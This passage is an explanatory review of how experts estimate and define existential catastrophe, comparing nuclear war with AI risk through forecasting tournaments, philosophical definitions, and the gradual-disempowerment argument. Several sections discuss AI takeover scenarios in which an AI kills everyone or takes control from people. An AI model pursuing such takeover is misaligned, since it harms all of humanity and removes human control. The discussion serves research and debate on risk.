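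Question wording can also mislead the people who publish the results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later say that AI had followed a rapid path. The average expert answered 23 percent, and the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report in November after readers objected, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

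Agreement among estimates does not show that they are right. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers varied far less than the human researchers' did. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written. Human experts also read one another's estimates, so four surveys with similar figures may provide much less evidence than four independent ones would.

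### Forecasts that nobody can score

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe extinction as a subject where such feedback comes slowly and where good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will say almost nothing about who was right in 2022. Survival would favour the superforecasters' nuclear estimate over the experts' by a factor of

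(1 − 0.00074) ÷ (1 − 0.0055) ≈ 1.005

And if humanity is not here, nobody will be left to collect the prize.

The institute tried to avoid this problem by rewarding people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The people who did best at it gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for the whole group. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that careful thinkers worry less. The superforecasters also beat the experts mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. This doesn't show that they are better at predicting what AI will do.

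Short-range questions offer a better test, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

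Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. The results therefore don't show that the experts are right about extinction as well. The forecasting errors on AI weaken one reason for low estimates, that powerful AI is a long way off, but not the view that an AI would have trouble reaching everyone or would have no reason to try.

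Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, with money offered for good arguments, neither side had appreciably changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people were looking to confirm what they already believed on a subject where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants blamed the format, because they had dozens of questions to get through and often waited a week or more for replies to written comments. One would have preferred live calls.

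### Doing without probabilities

Willis and colleagues decided not to base their assessment on figures like these. They argue that the evidence is too sparse for many of the risks, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. Structured questioning of experts can help when data are thin, but Willis and colleagues doubt that it helps with dangers this new. They would have low confidence in such estimates from any source "for the foreseeable future".

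Willis and colleagues also object to using probabilities to rank the threats. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and telescopes, whereas the chance of a nuclear war depends on decisions that leaders haven't made yet. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80 percent. Listing the two kinds of estimate together hides how different they are. So they describe how each disaster could unfold, what it would do, how good the evidence is, and at what points people could stop it. They add that low confidence in an estimate is different from a low probability, which people on both sides of the argument about AI tend to forget.

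This is a sensible way to plan for any one threat, but it is less help to someone dividing a budget between threats, because every division implies a view about which danger is larger or easier to reduce. When the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI risk, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent. It also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks. In their final answers, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk.

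## Would another definition change the list?

Toby Ord's one in six and the AI researchers' 5 percent both include futures in which people survive, so part of the disagreement about which threats are worst is about what to count. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys the available definitions. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, was not trying to sort particular threats, but the ranking of an all-out nuclear war and an AI takeover sometimes reverses depending on which of the definitions is used.

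### From the species to its potential

The simplest definition is the extinction of the human species. An AI that killed everyone would meet it, but a nuclear war that left survivors would not, even if they never rebuilt. Greaves finds two faults with this definition. Humanity will die out eventually however well things go, because the universe will run down, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. She also thinks the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad if people evolved into another species, or if other intelligent beings with feelings took their place.

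She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, meaning able to feel. The war still does not meet this definition, and the AI takeover meets it only if the AI cannot feel. If the AI can feel, intelligent, sentient life from Earth would continue even after the AI had killed all 8.3 billion people.

Greaves also wants to cover disasters that are about as bad as extinction. Her first example is a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology. She considers counting any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. This definition would include the nuclear war without recovery, but it may exclude an AI takeover, because machines with good lives could supply as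 much value as people would have.

| What happens | Does the species end? | Does intelligent, sentient life from Earth end? | Does most future value disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, and survivors rebuild | no | no | probably not |
| Nuclear war, and advanced technology never returns | no | no | probably |
| An AI without feelings kills everyone | yes | yes | yes, unless it creates beings with good lives |
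| A conscious AI civilisation kills everyone and flourishes | yes | no | perhaps not |
| AI takes control, and people live on without power | no | no | depends on how people and AI systems live |

Nobody could apply the test of lost value at the time, since survivors of a war would not know whether their descendants would recover. The test could also count helping a stranger across the road as a catastrophe, if the help changed who was born later and so led to a permanent dictatorship a century from now. Greaves finds this a little strange.

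She prefers to use expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. The share of value that an event destroys is then

share lost = (V before − V after) ÷ (V before − V if extinct)

where each V is the expected value of the future. An event is an existential catastrophe if the share is large, and she suggests a threshold of 90 or perhaps 50 percent. To take invented numbers, suppose that the future is worth 100 units now and nothing after extinction. If the survivors of a nuclear war had a 90 percent chance of recovering fully, and would otherwise achieve almost nothing, the war would destroy 10 percent of the value. It would carry a risk of existential catastrophe without being one itself. An AI takeover with an 80 percent chance of making the future worthless, and a 20 percent chance of leaving it as good as before, would pass the 50 percent threshold but not the 90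 percent one.

Most researchers, including Bostrom and Ord, instead define an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, a war that left enough people to rebuild would destroy none of it. Greaves objects to this reading of potential. She gives the example of a world dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of falling. The best future is still possible, but the dictatorship looks like an existential catastrophe. She concludes that "potential" makes sense only as another name for expected value.

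### Who counts as humanity?

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, rejects the idea that machines could take humanity's place. She begins with cases in which people survive but humanity seems to be over. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched.

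These cases suggest that humanity is more than living bodies. But if humanity were only reason, culture and flourishing, conscious machines could continue it without any people. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for AI systems with better lives. She avoids this conclusion by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Under that definition, an AI that replaced people would end humanity, however well it lived, and she considers that outcome no better than ordinary extinction.

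Her reason for including bodies comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It matters to us who writes the music, even if it may not matter to the universe, because we feel kinship with our own kind. That is a good reason for people to want human beings to survive, but a weaker reason to think that a world of happy machines would be no better than an empty one.

Her definition could also cover some nuclear wars. Besides the virus, she mentions a collapse after which people never regain their former technology. This comparison is less convincing, because people reasoned, made art and often lived well for thousands of years before the steam engine. A war without recovery would end humanity in her sense only if the survivors lost those things too.

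In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) tests the definitions with two other cases. In the first, people evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, which is extinction but hardly a disaster. In the second, someone makes computer copies of a religious extremist's mind. The copies make themselves superintelligent, kill everyone, then settle the universe and live happily. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered.

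Bostrom's 2013 wording refers to a potential for "desirable future development", so he could reply that a future belonging to murderous fanatics is not desirable. Torres instead suggests counting harm to the present population "or any future population that we care about". Both wordings handle the case of the fanatics, but both depend on someone judging which futures are good. Torres also objects to the word "permanent", because it excludes a collapse that lasts a billion years before civilisation recovers. Measuring lost value would solve this, though Greaves keeps "permanent" in her preferred definition.

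### How certain does anyone have to be?

People who agree on a definition can still classify a threat differently if they require different amounts of evidence. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted nuclear war as an existential risk as long as nobody could rule out extinction, whereas Scouras sees no credible scenario in which it kills everyone. Even if they agreed on every fact about soot and fallout, and both thought that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, nuclear war would still be an existential risk under Bostrom's rule, and Scouras could still say that extinction was not a credible outcome.

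Bostrom did not follow his own rule strictly. In the same paper he left supervolcanoes, supernovae and solar flares off his list because they seemed too unlikely to end humanity, though nobody could rule it out. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of how researchers study extinction, describes a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that simple arithmetic favours handing over the wallet. Some cut-off is hard to avoid, because someone who took every conceivable route to extinction seriously would be open to the same trick.

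The usual list stays the same across a wide range of cut-offs for how likely an event must be to kill everyone if it happens. Suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would leave nobody alive, and that one AI takeover in four would, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses. Any cut-off between 0.1 and 25 percent then puts AI on the list and leaves nuclear war off it. Under Bostrom's rule, the cut-off is lower and both qualify. A reader who wanted proof that existing technology could kill everyone would reject both.

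A cut-off could instead apply to the overall chance of extinction, which also depends on how likely the war or takeover is. The superforecasters of 2022 put both risks below half a percent, so a cut-off of 1 percent would exclude both.

### AI futures that people survive

Flawed superintelligence appears twice in Bostrom's 2002 paper. In one version it kills everyone, and in the other it takes over and realises only a small part of what the future could have held, which he called a "shriek". He also described "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

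*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of this kind that could happen without machines rebelling. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well largely because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better, companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to rivals that didn't.

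Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and government. Because humanity permanently loses the ability to choose its future, this falls within the wide class of existential risks, though not the narrow one. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

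*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of AI catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a single overwhelming event. In an "accumulative" one, harms such as manipulation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends much like a nuclear war from which civilization never recovers, so anyone who calls AI existential because of it should be willing to include nuclear war too. Nuclear war may even fit the category better, because it would burn cities and cool the climate, whereas an institutional collapse might leave farms, factories and libraries standing. The reasons for expecting survivors of a war to rebuild would also apply to survivors of an institutional collapse.

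Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that in both of these gradual accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He points out that people react to what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause political upheaval before the most capable systems arrive.

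Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this, arguing that AI could help governments predict and stop protests. But that would work best late in the process, and people could organise much earlier, while governments still needed their work and taxes. Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would gradually lose power without conflict, but he expects that the conflict could be severe.

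### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the wide definition builds in the values of a small group. They trace it to three beliefs: that people should become enhanced "posthuman" beings, that total well-being is what matters, and that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do. Most people probably don't hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would accept that total well-being is what matters.

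Their best example is a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. The reason lies in the number of lives that he thinks are possible. His 10¹⁶ lives for a humanity that stays on Earth are very few beside the 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives that he has estimated computers spread across the universe could run. The peaceful future would therefore contain only

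10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻⁴²

of the possible lives. Someone who counts simulated lives equally would see an almost total loss, and someone who gives them no weight might see no loss at all.

Torres makes a similar point about the word "potential". A transhumanist might measure it by technology and economic growth, and others by happiness. Someone who wanted humanity to return to hunting and gathering might think that a war that permanently ended industry had helped to fulfil humanity's potential.

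Ord responds by leaving "potential" open. He wants humanity to make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do with the future, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. They concede that almost everyone would reject certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that most people could agree on avoiding extinction.

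The narrow definition doesn't remove values from the argument either. As Greaves notes, some people think humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement. They could agree with everyone else about which events would cause extinction and still see no reason to prevent them.

Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject into four: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the study of global catastrophes, and the study of what could cause extinction. This would let scientists estimate how many people would survive a nuclear war without first deciding whether a future without industry would be a tragedy. It might also stop journalists from reporting Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, a mistake Cremer and Kemp say the media make repeatedly.

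### Charges of exaggeration

Scouras suspects that some people call nuclear war an extinction threat for political reasons. He writes of "nuclear doom mongering" by activists and scientists who seem to think the public will support disarmament more readily if it fears extinction.

The charge is old. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, found "little or no scientific basis" for the idea that a nuclear war could kill most or all of the world's population. He listed possible reasons for the belief, including exaggeration to stimulate action and exaggeration to justify inaction. Sagan (1983) complained of pressure from the other direction, writing that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist and thought it unwise to frighten the public when nuclear weapons were supposedly keeping the peace. Pittock (1984), in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*,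 objected that the people Martin criticised were sincere and thoughtful. Martin replied that the political conclusions rested on values as well as scientific facts.

Martin published his critique a year before the first nuclear winter study. He still seems to have been right that a nuclear war would not kill everyone, but he may have been wrong that it would not kill most people. The later estimate of more than five billion famine deaths is about 60 percent of the people alive today.

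Critics make similar charges about AI, as Carl Shulman did against Soares and Yudkowsky. Cremer and Kemp write that a field looking for one hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think the field prioritizes AI over better-understood dangers such as climate change partly because nobody can yet rule out the more speculative scenarios. They also note that the field gets much of its money from very rich donors and that its ideas resemble those popular in Silicon Valley.

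A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, so the claim still has to be checked against the evidence. Nuclear weapons exist, so researchers can calculate some of their effects. Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so both the warnings about superintelligence and the accusations that they are exaggerated are much harder to check.

The people warning of extinction also have different interests. The activists Scouras criticises want fewer nuclear weapons, whereas some of those warning about AI run the companies building it and may want to make their products sound powerful.

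### What the label changes

Top AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI and calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", so people could sign it without believing that either of those might kill everyone.

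The AI extinction statement mentions nuclear war to show how seriously governments should take AI. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same effort. Those countries cooperated without agreeing on whether nuclear war could end humanity. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their long-range weapons while scientists were still arguing about nuclear winter.

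The label can still affect who gets money and attention. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers who follow Bostrom's early approach give little weight to disasters that humanity would recover from, even ones that killed huge numbers of people.

Cremer and Kemp also warn that fear of extinction can justify emergency powers. The threat of sudden nuclear war helped justify letting the American president order a nuclear attack alone, and led to much greater military secrecy. They doubt that either change made the country safer. A government that believed AI could kill everyone might claim similar powers over computers and the people who use them.

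The definition also affects which remedies look sufficient. If the danger is a misaligned AI that kills everyone, the main task is to align such systems or not build them. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its maker's intentions would not prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions it makes, so that people can notice they are losing influence while they still have enough to act. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, so a government could do everything its signatories asked and still end up with a population that was healthy and comfortable but no longer decided anything important.
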